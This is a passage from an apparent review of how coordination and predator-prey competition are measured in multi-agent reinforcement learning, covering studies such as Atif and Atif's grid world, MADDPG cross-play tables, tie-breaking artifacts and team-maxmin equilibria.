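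One team learned with MADDPG, a deep learning method that uses every agent's state and actions to estimate values during training. The other two followed fixed rules. "Chasers" accelerated straight towards the prey and ignored each other. "Springs" also headed for the prey, but simulated springs between them linked their movements. The prey learned in all three cases.

| Team | Mean reward | Influence of one predator on the others |
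|---|---|---|
| Chasers | 1.85 | None detectable |
| Springs | 4.29 | Strong |
| Learned | 13.70 | Very weak |

Barton and colleagues describe the rewards as log-scaled, but they also call the learned team's reward roughly ten times higher, which fits ordinary averages better. If the rewards are ordinary averages, the learned team earned about seven times as much as the Chasers.

The influence scores come from convergent cross mapping, which ecologists use to look for causal links between two series of measurements. If predator A's movements affect predator B, then B's movements should contain information about A's. *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series* (Yuan and Shou, 2022) explains how to test for this. The researcher takes B's last few positions and searches the rest of the record for times when B moved in nearly the same way. The researcher then predicts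 A's current position by averaging A's positions at those times, giving more weight to the closest matches.

Suppose B's last three positions along one axis were 3, 4 and 6, and A was at 7 and 8 during the two closest matches to that sequence. If the matches are weighted equally, A's predicted position is 7.5. The researcher repeats this for many moments and correlates A's predicted positions with its actual ones. If A influences B, the correlation should rise as the researcher uses more of the record, because a longer record contains closer matches. This rise is the "convergence" in the method's name. *Distinguishing time-delayed causal interactions using convergent cross mapping* (Ye, Deyle and colleagues, 2015) found influence in both directions in a laboratory culture where one microbe hunted another, with the prey's numbers responding sooner than the predators'.

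This test is misleading for a team of predators because they share the same prey. Even two Chasers that ignore each other both follow it, so the movements of one contain information about the other's. Barton and colleagues therefore replaced one predator's behaviour at test time with the motion of a double pendulum, which did not pursue the prey. The other predators' movements could then contain information about the pendulum's motion only if they responded to it, or if the prey dodged it and they followed the prey. The prey's dodging seems to have had little effect, since the Chasers' score was indistinguishable from zero.

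The replacement also avoids a known weakness of cross mapping. Ye and colleagues note that when one series drives another very strongly, the two can synchronize, and the method then wrongly finds influence in both directions. *Limits to Causal Inference with State-Space Reconstruction for Infectious Disease* reports similar false results for simulated disease strains with synchronized cycles. A predator that follows a fixed pendulum motion cannot respond to its partners, so influence could run only from it to them.

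The test could still have missed some teamwork. Predators that respond to a hunting partner may ignore one that swings about aimlessly. Each predator could also habitually cover its own part of the arena, which requires no response to the others during the hunt. Barton and colleagues recorded only ten test episodes for each kind of team and do not mention repeating the training. Their results are good evidence that reward can rise greatly without a similar rise in mutual influence, but weaker evidence that the learned predators did not work together at all.

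In *Coordination-driven learning in multi-agent problem spaces* (2018), Barton, Waytowich and Asher proposed making the influence score part of what agents learn to maximize. But influence does not always help. A predator that keeps getting in its partner's way influences it strongly. The Springs had by far the highest influence scores but earned less than a third of the learned team's reward.

### Independent and centralized predators on two boards

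Atif and Atif tested whether centralized learning helps predators coordinate. It might help because it learns the values of joint actions. They used Atif's open-source grid world, with two predators and two prey on either a 5×5 board with two obstacles or an 8×8 board with six. A predator captures a prey by ending a step on the prey's cell, and the prey stays on the board. The episode ends after two captures or 200 steps.

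Agents may share cells, so the small board has 23⁴ possible states, or about 280,000, and the larger one has 58⁴, or about 11.3 million. Either the predators and prey are equally fast, or one side can move two cells per step. Stamina is either unlimited or capped at five units. When it is capped, each move uses as many units as the agent's speed, and each step of rest restores one. The three speed settings and two stamina settings make six combinations.

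A predator receives 100 for a capture and loses 5 at every step, and a captured prey loses 100. Agents also receive a small extra reward based on distance. A predator that closes in from three cells away to two, for instance, gets 0.9 × (−2) + 3 = 1.2. The four learning methods use these rewards differently:

| Method | Values in the table for each state | Learns from | Chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
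| Independent | Own 5 actions | Own reward | Own best action |
| Independent with team reward | Own 5 actions | Team's summed reward | Own best action |
| Centralized | 25 joint actions | Team's summed reward | Own best action, averaged over the partner's 5 |
| Centralized with joint execution | 25 joint actions | Team's summed reward | Best joint action |

The averaging in the third method can make a predator miss a good joint action. Suppose that blocking an exit is worth 20 if the partner drives the prey towards it and −5 if the partner takes any of its four other actions. The average is (20 − 4 × 5)/5 = 0. If chasing is worth 3 whatever the partner does, the predator chases, even though its table contains the joint action worth 20. This problem is closely related to relative overgeneralization. With joint execution, the predators would carry out the joint action worth 20.

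Every condition had ten seeds, each with its own obstacle layout, and 200,000 training episodes. The share of random moves fell from 100% to 10% over roughly the first 23,000 episodes. Predator and prey teams, each either independent or centralized, trained against each other in all four pairings. Here, self-play means both teams use the same learning method, and cross-play means they use different ones.

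### Measuring whether a pair beats its parts

Atif and Atif wrote down twelve predictions and rules for judging them before computing any coordination measure on the trained agents. They report verdicts on eleven, all for the 5×5 board. The twelfth concerned an earlier training length on the larger board, where the coordination measurements were exploratory.

Coordination was measured in replays of 500 episodes with learning switched off. Agents' behaviour drifts while they are learning, and two drifting series can look related when neither affects the other. Yuan and Shou give the example of separate cultures of yeast and bacteria, whose numbers correlate because both are growing. Papadopoulos and Psannis demonstrate the problem for learning agents in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), using two games with different payoffs.

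The replays provided seven measures:

| Measure | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Splitting up | Share of steps in which the predators have different nearest prey |
| Catching together | How often both predators are on or beside the prey's cell at a capture |
| Flanking | How often two predators close to the same prey are on opposite sides of it |
| Move dependence | How much one predator's move reveals about the other's in the same situation |
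| Partner swap | Extra capture time with a random partner or one from another seed |
| Pair beats its parts | The pair's gain in captures, minus its members' separate gains |
| Prey spacing | How far apart the two prey stay |

Atif and Atif compared the predators with random ones that faced the same trained prey, so that the prey's behaviour would not count as the predators' teamwork. For the sixth measure, they also gave each trained predator a random partner. If r is the number of captures per step and R is a random predator, the pair's extra gain is

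G = [r(A, B) − r(R, R)] − [r(A, R) − r(R, R)] − [r(R, B) − r(R, R)]

Suppose two random predators make 2 captures per 100 steps, A and a random partner make 5, and B and a random partner make 4. A adds 3 captures and B adds 2, so A and B together should make 2 + 3 + 2 = 7 if their contributions add up. If they make 9, G is 2 captures per 100 steps. If they make 6, G is −1, perhaps because they get in each other's way.

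A positive G means that the predators gain from hunting together, but they may not be responding to each other, since prey fleeing from predator A may simply run into predator B. Atif and Atif therefore say that a team coordinates only if G is positive and the team also catches prey together or flanks them more often than random predators do.

A difference counted only if it reached a minimum size, went in the same direction in at least eight of the ten seeds and was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For the pair's gain, the minimum was 5% of the team's capture rate, or 0.45 captures per 100 steps in the example. With ten seeds, the lowest possible p-value is 2/1,024, or about 0.002, which becomes 0.047 after correction for 24 comparisons. Even an effect found in every seed therefore barely passes the significance test, which could easily miss a real but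 less consistent effect.

### Predators that gather without coordinating

On the 5×5 board, the trained predators caught prey together more often than random predators in 20 of the 24 combinations of pairing and setting, by up to 42 percentage points. But they flanked less than random predators in 21 combinations, usually approaching from the same side, and the pair outperformed its individual members in only two. Atif and Atif point out that two predators would produce this pattern if each chased the nearest prey.

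In both exceptions, independent predators hunted centralized prey with unlimited stamina. The pair's extra gain was 0.9 captures per 100 steps when the predators were faster and 2.3 when the prey were faster. Atif and Atif call these results fragile, partly because both effects disappeared when the agents stopped making random moves. Their other reason, that the results only just passed the significance test, carries little weight because no result could have passed by more.

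Centralized learning did not improve coordination. On the small board, centralized predators caught prey together less often than independent ones in all 12 comparisons, by 5 to 21 percentage points. On the 8×8 board, neither method produced coordination in any combination.

Tsutsui and colleagues had found that slow predators collaborated more, so Atif and Atif predicted the same. Instead, relative to random predators, trained predators caught prey together most often when predators and prey were equally fast, and least often when the prey were faster. Limited stamina made joint catches less frequent in 11 of 12 comparisons, which also contradicted their prediction.

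The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. In the continuous arena of Tsutsui and colleagues, the clearest sign of collaboration was a predator that waited away from the prey while its partner chased it. If the chaser then made the capture, it would not count as catching together, which requires both predators to be within a step of the prey. The pair's extra gain is a better measure of this kind of teamwork, and the larger of the two gains that Atif and Atif found came with faster prey. Their independent predators were also rewarded individually, and in the earlier study, too, slow pairs with individual reward did no better than expected from independent hunters. The studies also differed in the number of prey, speed difference and learning method, so it is hard to say which difference matters most.

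### The costs and one benefit of centralized learning

Atif and Atif measured performance by capture time, the average episode length over the last 10,000 training episodes. Centralized learning made both predators and prey perform worse. Predators took up to 18.2 steps longer to finish a hunt, and prey survived up to 24.4 fewer steps. The decline was statistically significant in 22 of 24 comparisons on the small board and all 24 on the larger one.

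Self-play alone would not have shown that centralized learning made both teams worse, because worse predators lengthen a hunt and worse prey shorten it, so the two effects partly cancel out. If the switch to centralized learning adds 10 steps through worse predators and removes 6 through worse prey, self-play episodes become about 4 steps longer. If worse prey remove 15 steps instead, episodes become about 5 steps shorter, and centralized learning appears to produce better hunters. On the small board, centralized self-play took 7.6 steps longer than independent self-play at equal speed, but 8.3 steps less with faster predators and limited stamina. Cross-play showed that centralized learning made both predators and prey worse in both settings.

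Independent learners with a team reward help separate the effects of the centralized learners' summed reward and joint table. Of the 7.6 extra steps at equal speed, 3.3 came from the summed reward and 4.3 from the joint table. On the larger board, the joint table made no measurable difference in five of the six settings, while the summed reward shortened episodes by 4.9 to 10.9 steps in five. Atif and Atif cannot tell whether the shorter episodes reflect better predators or worse prey, because they tested the independent learners with a team reward only in self-play. Summing the rewards also changes their scale, so the comparison does not completely isolate credit assignment.

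Most of the self-play gap at equal speed depended on the extra reward for distance. Without that reward, the gap shrank to at most 1.4 steps on either board. More training did not help the centralized learners catch up, and the gap roughly doubled when Atif and Atif trained three seeds on the small board for a million episodes.

Only joint execution had a clear benefit. On the 5×5 board with faster prey and unlimited stamina, it cut the time centralized predators took to catch centralized prey from 40.8 to 23.7 steps, a 42% reduction that held in all ten seeds. The pair outperformed its separate parts and flanked more than ordinary centralized predators. In a later check, however, the predators caught prey together no more often than random predators, so Atif and Atif do not count this as full coordination. It is still their best evidence that predators hunted better by acting as a pair.

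Joint execution helped little or not at all in the other small-board settings, and it slowed capture by 5.7 steps with faster predators and limited stamina. On the 8×8 board, it slowed capture by 6–15% in every setting and seed, probably because the predators lacked experience. In 80–94% of cases on that board, they had never tried the joint action rated best in the table, compared with 14–27% on the small board.

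Atif and Atif also tested how well the predators coped with prey that adapted to them. They took the predators from independent self-play, stopped their learning and trained new prey against them for 100,000 episodes. On the small board with unlimited stamina, the new prey survived 10.7 to 47.3 steps longer than the original prey, so the predators had weaknesses that their usual opponents had not exploited. In the other conditions, the results were inconclusive because the new prey were still improving when training ended.

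### How a tie-breaking rule changed the ranking

When several actions have the same highest value, a learner needs a rule for choosing between them. In the usual code, independent learners take the first of the tied actions on the list, while centralized learners pick one at random. Atif and Atif used random choice for both in their main comparison, then tested what the usual difference would have done. The table shows how many steps longer centralized self-play took than independent self-play on the 8×8 board:

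| Setting | Usual rules | Random choice for both |
|---|---|---|
| Equal speed | +5.5 | −5.6 |
| Equal speed, limited stamina | +6.4 | −10.9 |
| Faster predators | +8.4 | +0.4 |
| Faster predators, limited stamina | +6.2 | −5.8 |
| Faster prey | +0.2 | −6.2 |
| Faster prey, limited stamina | +13.4 | −4.6 |

All these differences are statistically significant except those of +0.4 and +0.2. Under the usual tie-breaking rules, independent self-play captured prey faster in five settings. With random tie-breaking for both, centralized self-play was faster in five, though mostly because centralized prey were easier to catch. On the 5×5 board, the tie-breaking rule changed capture time by at most two steps.

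The rule mattered so much on the larger board because the agents had left so much untried. They reached only about half of the possible states, and about half of those only once. Every value starts at zero and most rewards are negative, so an untried action usually has a higher value than one the agent has tried. If a predator has tried three actions in a state and values them at −4, −7 and −9, its two untried actions tie for the highest value, at zero. In 51–82% of cases on the 8×8 board, the action that independent learners rated best was one they had never tried. For centralized learners, this happened in 87–94% of cases.

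The first action on the list is "move right", so agents that always choose the first tied action tend to move the same way. When both teams did this, games ended 6.5 to 18.0 steps sooner than when both broke ties at random, mostly because of how the prey broke ties.

The habit of taking the first tied action also made predators look coordinated. In all 12 combinations of method and setting, predators with this habit showed more dependence between their moves than those that broke ties at random. But they did not catch prey together more often, and the pair did not outperform its individual members. Researchers who measured only the dependence between moves could have mistaken a shared default for teamwork.

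Atif and Atif propose three checks for comparisons of this kind. First, researchers should play trained and random agents against the same random opponents to confirm that training helped. The 8×8 agents passed this check, as trained predators caught random prey 1.14 to 1.45 times faster than random predators did. Second, researchers should measure coverage, meaning how many of the possible states and joint actions came up in training, and how often an agent's top-rated action was one it had never taken. The 8×8 agents did badly on this check. Third, researchers should break ties the same way for all methods and report the rule.

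### Evaluation protocols that compare scores

Following standard evaluation advice would probably not have revealed the problem. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 75 studies of cooperative learning from 2016 to 2022 and proposed a common evaluation procedure. Under this procedure, researchers by default train each method ten times, test it for 32 episodes at regular intervals and report its returns with 95% confidence intervals. They also publish their code, settings and raw results.

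The review found good reasons for such a standard. A third of the studies reported no proper measure of uncertainty, and results for QMIX on the same StarCraft map varied widely between studies. The choice of maps could also change the result. QMIX outperformed VDN across 14 maps, but the difference disappeared on six of them that Gorsane and colleagues picked, with a mix of difficulties typical of published work.

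The protocol would make it harder to present chance or selectively reported results as progress. But it includes no random agents and no measure of coverage or of how agents work together. It combines results from different tasks by rescaling each task's scores so that the lowest-scoring method gets 0 and the highest gets 1. If three methods score 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2, their rescaled scores are 0, 0.5 and 1, even if random agents would also score 2.0. The tie-breaking effect would have counted as a real difference between methods under this protocol, because it was large, repeatable and significant over ten seeds.

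Gorsane and colleagues also recommend testing in more than one environment. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) supports this advice. It found that many methods considered the best on StarCraft and a football game can do worse than standard ones on other fully cooperative tasks.

### Whether cooperative benchmarks require coordination

The main limitation of Atif and Atif's study is that one predator could capture prey alone. They built a version that requires two predators but did not run it, so their results do not show whether centralized learning helps when teamwork is necessary. They tested only two predators, two small boards and tabular learners, and did not tune the settings for each method. Their comparison with random predators may also miss some teamwork, because random predators often end up on opposite sides of the prey by chance.

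Cooking tasks show how much it matters whether cooperation is optional. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) studied Overcooked, a cooking game played on a grid. They counted how often one player's action made the other's next action possible and helped to complete a soup. Putting an onion on a counter qualifies if the partner picks it up and cooks it, but passing the onion back and forth does not.

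One study compared a kitchen where the players must pass ingredients to each other with one where either player can make soup alone. In teams of a person and a trained agent, the correlation between the score and the number of helpful exchanges was 0.81 when cooperation was required and 0.19 when it was optional. A strong correlation is almost inevitable in the first kitchen, because every soup depends on exchanges. In the second kitchen, agents trained with two different methods both scored 120 when paired with copies of themselves, but one pair averaged 10.2 helpful exchanges and the other 1.8.

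Biswas and colleagues also tried rewarding agents for these exchanges during training. In preliminary tests, agents made more exchanges, but the task score stayed about the same. Rewarding exchanges is safer than rewarding influence alone, because an exchange counts only if it contributes to a soup. However, the extra exchanges may not be very useful in that kitchen, since they didn't raise the score.

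*Coordination Matters* (Cardei, Landers and Doryab, 2026) also found that teams with similar scores can behave differently, in a task where agents choose jobs at different locations. If two agents choose the same job, the closer one keeps it and the other loses a step. In 121 of 276 comparisons between pairs of learning methods, the average scores were within 1% of each other. In 31 of those 121, one team had at least twice as many conflicts over jobs as the other, and in 38, one team lost at least twice as many steps as the other.

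Conflicts had little effect on the score in this task. When Cardei and colleagues penalized them during training, conflicts fell by 4% to 22%, depending on the method, while the task score changed by less than 0.4%. Teams can therefore have similar scores even when one behaves more wastefully than another.

A low conflict count can also be misleading, because agents that do almost nothing seldom get in each other's way. In a simulated warehouse, agents on one team rarely blocked each other, but the team averaged only 0.12 deliveries per episode. Another team's moves were blocked about 14 times as often, yet it averaged 2.7 deliveries. Measures of interference therefore need to be read alongside the score.

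Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues examined 37 scenarios from widely used cooperative benchmarks, including StarCraft-style battles and Overcooked, in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (2026). They trained agents with and without memory and measured how much one agent's behaviour revealed about another's. For example, if two agents each go left half the time, one agent's choice gives one bit of information about the other's when they always go in opposite directions, and none when they choose independently. The researchers also accounted for what the agents could see, so that two agents reacting to the same sight would not by itself count as coordination.

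| Finding | Scenarios out of 37 |
|---|---|
| Memory improves the score | 16 |
| One agent's private information helps predict another's action | 26 |
| Agents' simultaneous actions depend on each other | 24 |
| One agent's past helps predict another's next action | 30 |

Agents without memory did about as well as those with it in more than half of the scenarios, so many of these benchmarks are a weak test of whether agents can use what they saw earlier. The other three findings show that agents often came to depend on each other somewhat, but not that they needed to do so to score well. To test that, researchers would have to compare scores with and without coordination, as Atif and Atif do when they give a predator a random partner.

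The counts of dependence may also be too high. A scenario passed if, for at least one agent under any of the training methods, the measured dependence exceeded the average after shuffling the agents' actions. Yuan and Shou warn that shuffling is often a poor baseline when each value in a series depends on earlier ones. In their simulations of unrelated series, it produced false positives 30–92% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

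Only one group of benchmarks passed all four tests in every scenario. Barton and colleagues took their hunt from this group, a collection of continuous environments, but the three scenarios that Tessera and colleagues tested from it have no prey.

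## Measuring competition between predators and prey

A predator team's score depends on how its prey behave as well as on its own teamwork. If the prey follow a fixed rule, the score measures how well the predators hunt against that rule. If the prey also learn, the two sides adapt to each other, so the same score can reflect different levels of predator skill at different points in training.

### Scripted prey and learning prey

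The prey in Sharma and colleagues' grid world stay still whenever their random move would take them within a predator's range, and they never adapt to how the predators hunt. *Learning Implicit Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used the particle environment, a popular continuous arena, but replaced the prey with an agent that picks its actions uniformly at random. Such prey make teams easy to compare because every team faces the same opponent, so a higher score means better hunting. But scores against them don't indicate whether the teamwork would still succeed against prey that learned to exploit its weaknesses.

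*Boids of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reverses the arrangement. Its prey evolve against predators that follow one of four scripted hunting rules. The prey's survival improved over the generations, but the hunting rule limited the improvement. The rule also determined which features of the prey's movement were the same in all five trials. Behaviour that evolves against one scripted opponent may therefore be partly a response to that opponent's script.

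Researchers still use the particle environment's predator-prey task to test cooperation. *MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rewards predators for actions that change their teammates' future positions in useful ways, and reports final scores 26.9% higher on average than those of earlier methods across this task and two others. Comparing team scores on the predator-prey task isolates teamwork only if all the teams face the same prey.

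### Rewards that do not add up to zero

Predators and prey have opposed interests, but their rewards often do not add up to zero. By default, the particle environment has three predators and one faster prey. In the Farama Foundation's *Source code for pettingzoo.mpe.simple_tag.simple_tag*, each time a predator touches the prey, each of the three predators gains 10 and the prey loses 10, for a total of +20.

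The two sides' interests are just as opposed despite this surplus. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) defines a team zero-sum game as one in which every member of one team receives some payoff u and every member of the other receives −u. Three predators with +10 each and a prey with −10 fit this definition, and the total is positive only because the predators outnumber the prey.

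Under other parts of the reward rules, the prey's losses do not always equal the predators' combined gains. The particle environment's prey also loses reward for leaving the arena, but the predators gain nothing. In Atif and Atif's grid world, every predator on the prey's cell gains 100, but the prey loses 100 however many predators are there. The table leaves out that grid world's extra reward for distance.

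| Event in one step | Predators' total | Prey | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle environment: one predator touches the prey | +30 | −10 | +20 |
| Particle environment: no touch, prey on the arena's edge | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Atif and Atif: one of two predators captures a prey | +90 | −100 | −10 |
| Atif and Atif: both predators land on the prey | +190 | −100 | +90 |

The boundary penalty rises as the prey moves farther out. A prey at 1.5 times the edge's distance from the center loses about 2.7 per step, so spending three steps there lowers its reward by about 8, less than one touch would. A prey that flees this way can lower both the predators' reward and its own. A fall in the prey's reward therefore doesn't prove that the predators have improved, and capture counts are a safer measure of the competition.

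### Why scores are relative when both sides learn

Suppose that predators catch the prey in half of all episodes early in training and still do so at the end. It may look as though neither side has learned anything. Saved copies of the agents could reveal something quite different:

| | Early prey | Late prey |
|---|---|---|
| Early predators | 50% | 25% |
| Late predators | 75% | 50% |

Both sides have improved a lot, but the training curve stays flat because it follows only the diagonal of this table. In practice, the curve often swings. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) describes a "constant tug-of-war" in the particle environment, where predators that learn to cooperate raise their scores until the prey learns to dodge them. Population sizes in simulated ecosystems can swing in a similar way. According to *A brief review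 of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026), learning by predators tends to stabilize the populations, while learning by prey often makes them oscillate and sometimes collapse.

A weak prey can also make teamwork look unnecessary. If a lone predator catches its prey in 95% of episodes, two predators hunting independently should succeed in 99.75%, which leaves almost nothing for cooperation to add. If a better prey cuts the lone predator's success rate to 20%, two independent predators should succeed in 36% of episodes, and cooperation could add up to 64 percentage points. The current version of the particle task, Farama Foundation's *Simple Tag*, has an optional curriculum that starts the prey at half speed and then raises it to three quarters. In both stages the prey's top speed is below the predators', so a lone predator can run it down. The predators have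 much need of each other only when the prey moves at full speed, which is 30% faster than they can move.

### Comparing methods one role at a time

When each learning method trains both predators and prey, self-play scores can reward a method for producing bad prey, as they did for Atif and Atif's centralized learners in some settings. Cross-play between methods exposes this. In this made-up example, the numbers are capture rates:

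| | Prey trained by X | Prey trained by Y |
|---|---|---|
| Predators trained by X | 50% | 80% |
| Predators trained by Y | 40% | 60% |

In self-play, Y's predators catch 60% of the prey and X's catch 50%. But X's predators catch more of either kind of prey than Y's do, and X's prey escape more often from either kind of predator. Y scores higher in self-play because its prey are weaker by a larger margin than its predators: replacing X's prey with Y's raises the catch rate from 50% to 80%, and then replacing X's predators with Y's lowers it to 60%.

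*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced MADDPG and included an early cross-play table for a predator-prey task. Each MADDPG agent has two neural networks, an actor that chooses its actions and a critic that estimates during training how good those actions are. Because each agent has its own critic, the method works for agents with opposed rewards. The comparison method, DDPG, trains independent learners whose critics lack the other agents' information.

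Three slower predators chased a faster prey around three large obstacles in the continuous arena. The table shows the average number of touches per episode at two prey speeds:

| | MADDPG prey, 30% faster | DDPG prey, 30% faster | MADDPG prey, 100% faster | DDPG prey, 100% faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG predators | 11.0 | 16.1 | 0.202 | 0.405 |
| DDPG predators | 10.3 | 9.4 | 0.298 | 0.321 |

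Lowe and colleagues emphasize that MADDPG predators touched DDPG prey 16.1 times, while DDPG predators touched MADDPG prey only 10.3 times. This comparison changes both the predators' algorithm and the prey's. With the slower prey, MADDPG predators did better than DDPG predators against either type of prey, though only slightly against MADDPG prey. MADDPG prey did much better than DDPG prey against MADDPG predators and slightly worse against DDPG predators.

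The self-play problem arose with the faster prey. DDPG predators made 59% more touches in self-play than MADDPG predators did, but MADDPG's prey were harder for both kinds of predator to catch. Neither kind of predator was better overall, because MADDPG predators made more touches than DDPG predators against DDPG's prey, but fewer against MADDPG's prey. These results come from three training runs and have no measure of uncertainty, so the small differences may be due to chance.

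*Reducing Overestimation Bias in Multi-Agent Domains Using Double Centralized Critics* (2019) later tested MADDPG against a modified version, MATD3, in every pairing, with 20 trials each. MATD3 won the direct comparison in predator-prey but lost in a task about secret messages, where adapting quickly to the opponent helps.

Jiang and Lu (2018), in *Learning Attentional Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation*, ran a much larger contest, with 60 predators and 20 faster prey, in the same kind of continuous arena. Their method, ATOC, lets agents learn when to form small groups with their neighbours and exchange information. Each time a predator collided with a prey, the predator gained 10 points and the prey lost 10. Training settled after about 1,000 episodes with ATOC and 2,500 with CommNet, in which all agents communicate all the time.

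Jiang and Lu then played ATOC against DDPG, CommNet and a third communication method, with 30 test games for each pairing and predator scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. ATOC's predators scored higher against the other methods' prey than those methods' own predators did, which is good evidence that they were better hunters. The evidence for ATOC's prey is weaker, because the other methods' predators scored low against them but similarly low against prey trained by their own method. The results support Jiang and Lu's conclusion that ATOC's predators and prey both cope with unfamiliar opponents, but they do not show that ATOC's prey were much better than the others.

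### Training a fresh opponent

Cross-play ranks teams only against the opponents in the table, which may all miss the same weakness. A best-response test searches for weaknesses directly by freezing one side's policies and training a new opponent against them. Because the frozen side no longer changes, a single new prey can be trained with ordinary single-agent learning.

Suppose a predator team catches its original prey in 70% of episodes, but catches a fresh prey, trained against the frozen team, in only 45%. The fresh prey has gained 25 percentage points. If fresh predators trained against the original prey catch it in 80% of episodes, they have gained 10 points. The two gains add up to 35 points, which is the difference between 80 and 45.

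In a two-player zero-sum game, this sum is zero only at a Nash equilibrium. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) calls the sum NashConv and divides it by the number of players to get exploitability, which would be 17.5 points here. Both measures are still in use. *Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2026) adds up NashConv over the whole learning process, and *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) evaluates trained policies by their exploitability.

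A head-to-head result can greatly understate an agent's weakness. Timbers and colleagues used a standard learning method to train an agent for a small poker game. Its NashConv was 4.78, slightly worse than the 4.74 of a player that chose every action at random, yet it lost an average of only 0.72 per game to a much stronger program. That program played well in general but did not target this agent's particular mistakes.

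In large games nobody can calculate the best response exactly, so a trained opponent gives only a lower bound on how exploitable a team is. The opponent trained by Timbers and colleagues achieved only 69% of the available gain against a poker player that always called. Atif and Atif's test with fresh prey also gives only a lower bound in the settings where the prey were still improving when training ended.

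Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess player with one hidden flaw can be as exploitable as a player who always resigns. They suggest recording how much training the opponent needs to find a weakness. For a hunt, this means giving every team's fresh prey the same training budget and reporting its progress during training. Predator-prey rewards are often not zero-sum, so the prey's gain should be measured in captures. If it were measured in reward, a fresh prey could score better just by staying inside the arena.

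### Why a team may do worse than a single player

Teams complicate the theory because two predators that share a reward still make separate choices. A simple example is adapted from *Correlated strategies and team coordination* (Farina, 2021). A prey runs for the left or right exit, and both predators must be there to stop it. All three choose an exit at the same time. The team gets 1 if all three pick the same exit and 0 otherwise, and the prey's payoff is the negative of the team's.

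If predator A goes left with probability a and predator B with probability b, independently, they are both on the left with probability ab and both on the right with probability (1 − a)(1 − b). A prey that has learned these probabilities runs for the exit they cover together less often, so the team can be sure of only

min{ab, (1 − a)(1 − b)}

The predators' guaranteed chance of catching the prey is highest, at ¼, when a and b are both ½. They go to different exits half of the time, and when they go to the same exit, it is the right one half of the time. If one player controlled both predators, it could use a single coin toss to send them both left or both right, which would guarantee a ½ chance of a catch.

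A team's team-maxmin value is the best result it can guarantee when its members choose independently. The corresponding solution is a team-maxmin equilibrium, a concept from von Stengel and Koller's *Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (1997). The predators can do better without communicating during the hunt. Farina notes that they could agree on a plan beforehand and use a shared clock to generate the same random number. The advantage disappears if the prey can predict that number.

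In *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (2016), Basilico, Celli and colleagues call the ratio between the two guarantees the price of uncorrelation. The ratio is at most m^(n − 2) in games where each of n players, including the adversary, chooses once from m actions and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The exit game reaches this limit, since ½ divided by ¼ is 2 and the formula gives 2¹. For eight predators and one prey with five actions each, the limit is 5⁷ = 78,125. Most games will fall far below it, and in a hunt of many steps predators can watch each other and adjust. But *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (2017) found that the loss can also be arbitrarily large in games with many moves.

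The exit game also has a much worse equilibrium, in which both predators always guard the left exit and the prey always leaves through the right one. Neither predator can improve the result by moving alone, so the team gets 0 forever. A Nash equilibrium between teams is therefore a low standard for teamwork.

Best-response tests also need a different baseline for teams. In the exit game, any fixed prey uses one of the exits at least half of the time, so a fresh pair of predators can catch it with probability ½ or more by both going there. A fresh prey can limit any pair that chooses independently to a catch probability of ¼ or less. The two gains therefore total at least ¼, even if the original team plays its team-maxmin strategy. With two single players, a total this large would mean that at least one of them could have played better, but with teams, part of it may come from the lack of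 a shared signal.

### Learning in two-team games

The number of prey affects how hard these games are to solve. *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (2025) notes that with several predators and one adversary, algorithms can find an approximate Nash equilibrium in time that grows only polynomially with the precision required. Anagnostides and colleagues proved in June 2026 that this is no longer possible once each side has two members, unless a class of problems that researchers believe to be hard is in fact easy. Two-team games are then as hard as games with arbitrary payoffs, even though they have only two opposed goals.

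Learning can fail to reach an equilibrium even in very small games. *Towards convergence to Nash equilibria in two-team zero-sum games* (2021) constructs a game between two pairs in which each player picks heads or tails. In the only equilibrium, every player picks either side with equal probability. Four standard learning methods that start from random strategies have zero probability of reaching it, and averaging their strategies over time does not help. Anagnostides and colleagues see their hardness result as an explanation for such failures. That result concerns the worst case, so a particular hunt with two learning prey may still be easy, but researchers cannot assume that long training will make a contest between teams converge.

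### What a learning prey adds, and what it obscures

When the prey is scripted, a fixed convention such as "A always goes left" can settle which predator takes which role. A prey that learns can discover the convention and run the other way, so the predators have to vary their roles without losing track of each other. *Co-Evolving Complexity* (2025), which trained attackers and defenders together in a different kind of game, found that when one side stopped adapting, the other side's strategies soon stopped developing too.

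Lowe and colleagues warned that competing agents may overfit to the opponents they train with. To reduce this, they gave each side two sets of policies and picked one at random for each episode. In a hunt in continuous space with four predators, single-policy predators touched a single-policy prey an average of 0.201 times per episode, but touched a prey with two policies only 0.125 times. Predators with two policies did slightly better than those with one against both kinds of prey.

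When both sides learn, a change in score no longer has one obvious cause. Suppose a researcher lets the predators communicate, retrains both sides, and the capture rate rises from 50% to 60%. The predators may be coordinating better, each may have become a better chaser, or the new prey may have learned less. Testing the predators with and without communication against the same frozen prey, taken from several training runs, rules out weaker prey as the explanation. Replacing one predator with a random partner, as Atif and Atif did, helps to distinguish better coordination from better individual chasing. Training new prey against each team would then show whether the improvement lasts once the prey have had time to adapt.

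## Hunting games in which predators' interests partly conflict

Giving each predator its own reward lets researchers measure whether a predator exploits its partner and how much reward it gives up by helping, neither of which they can measure with a team reward.

### Greed and fear

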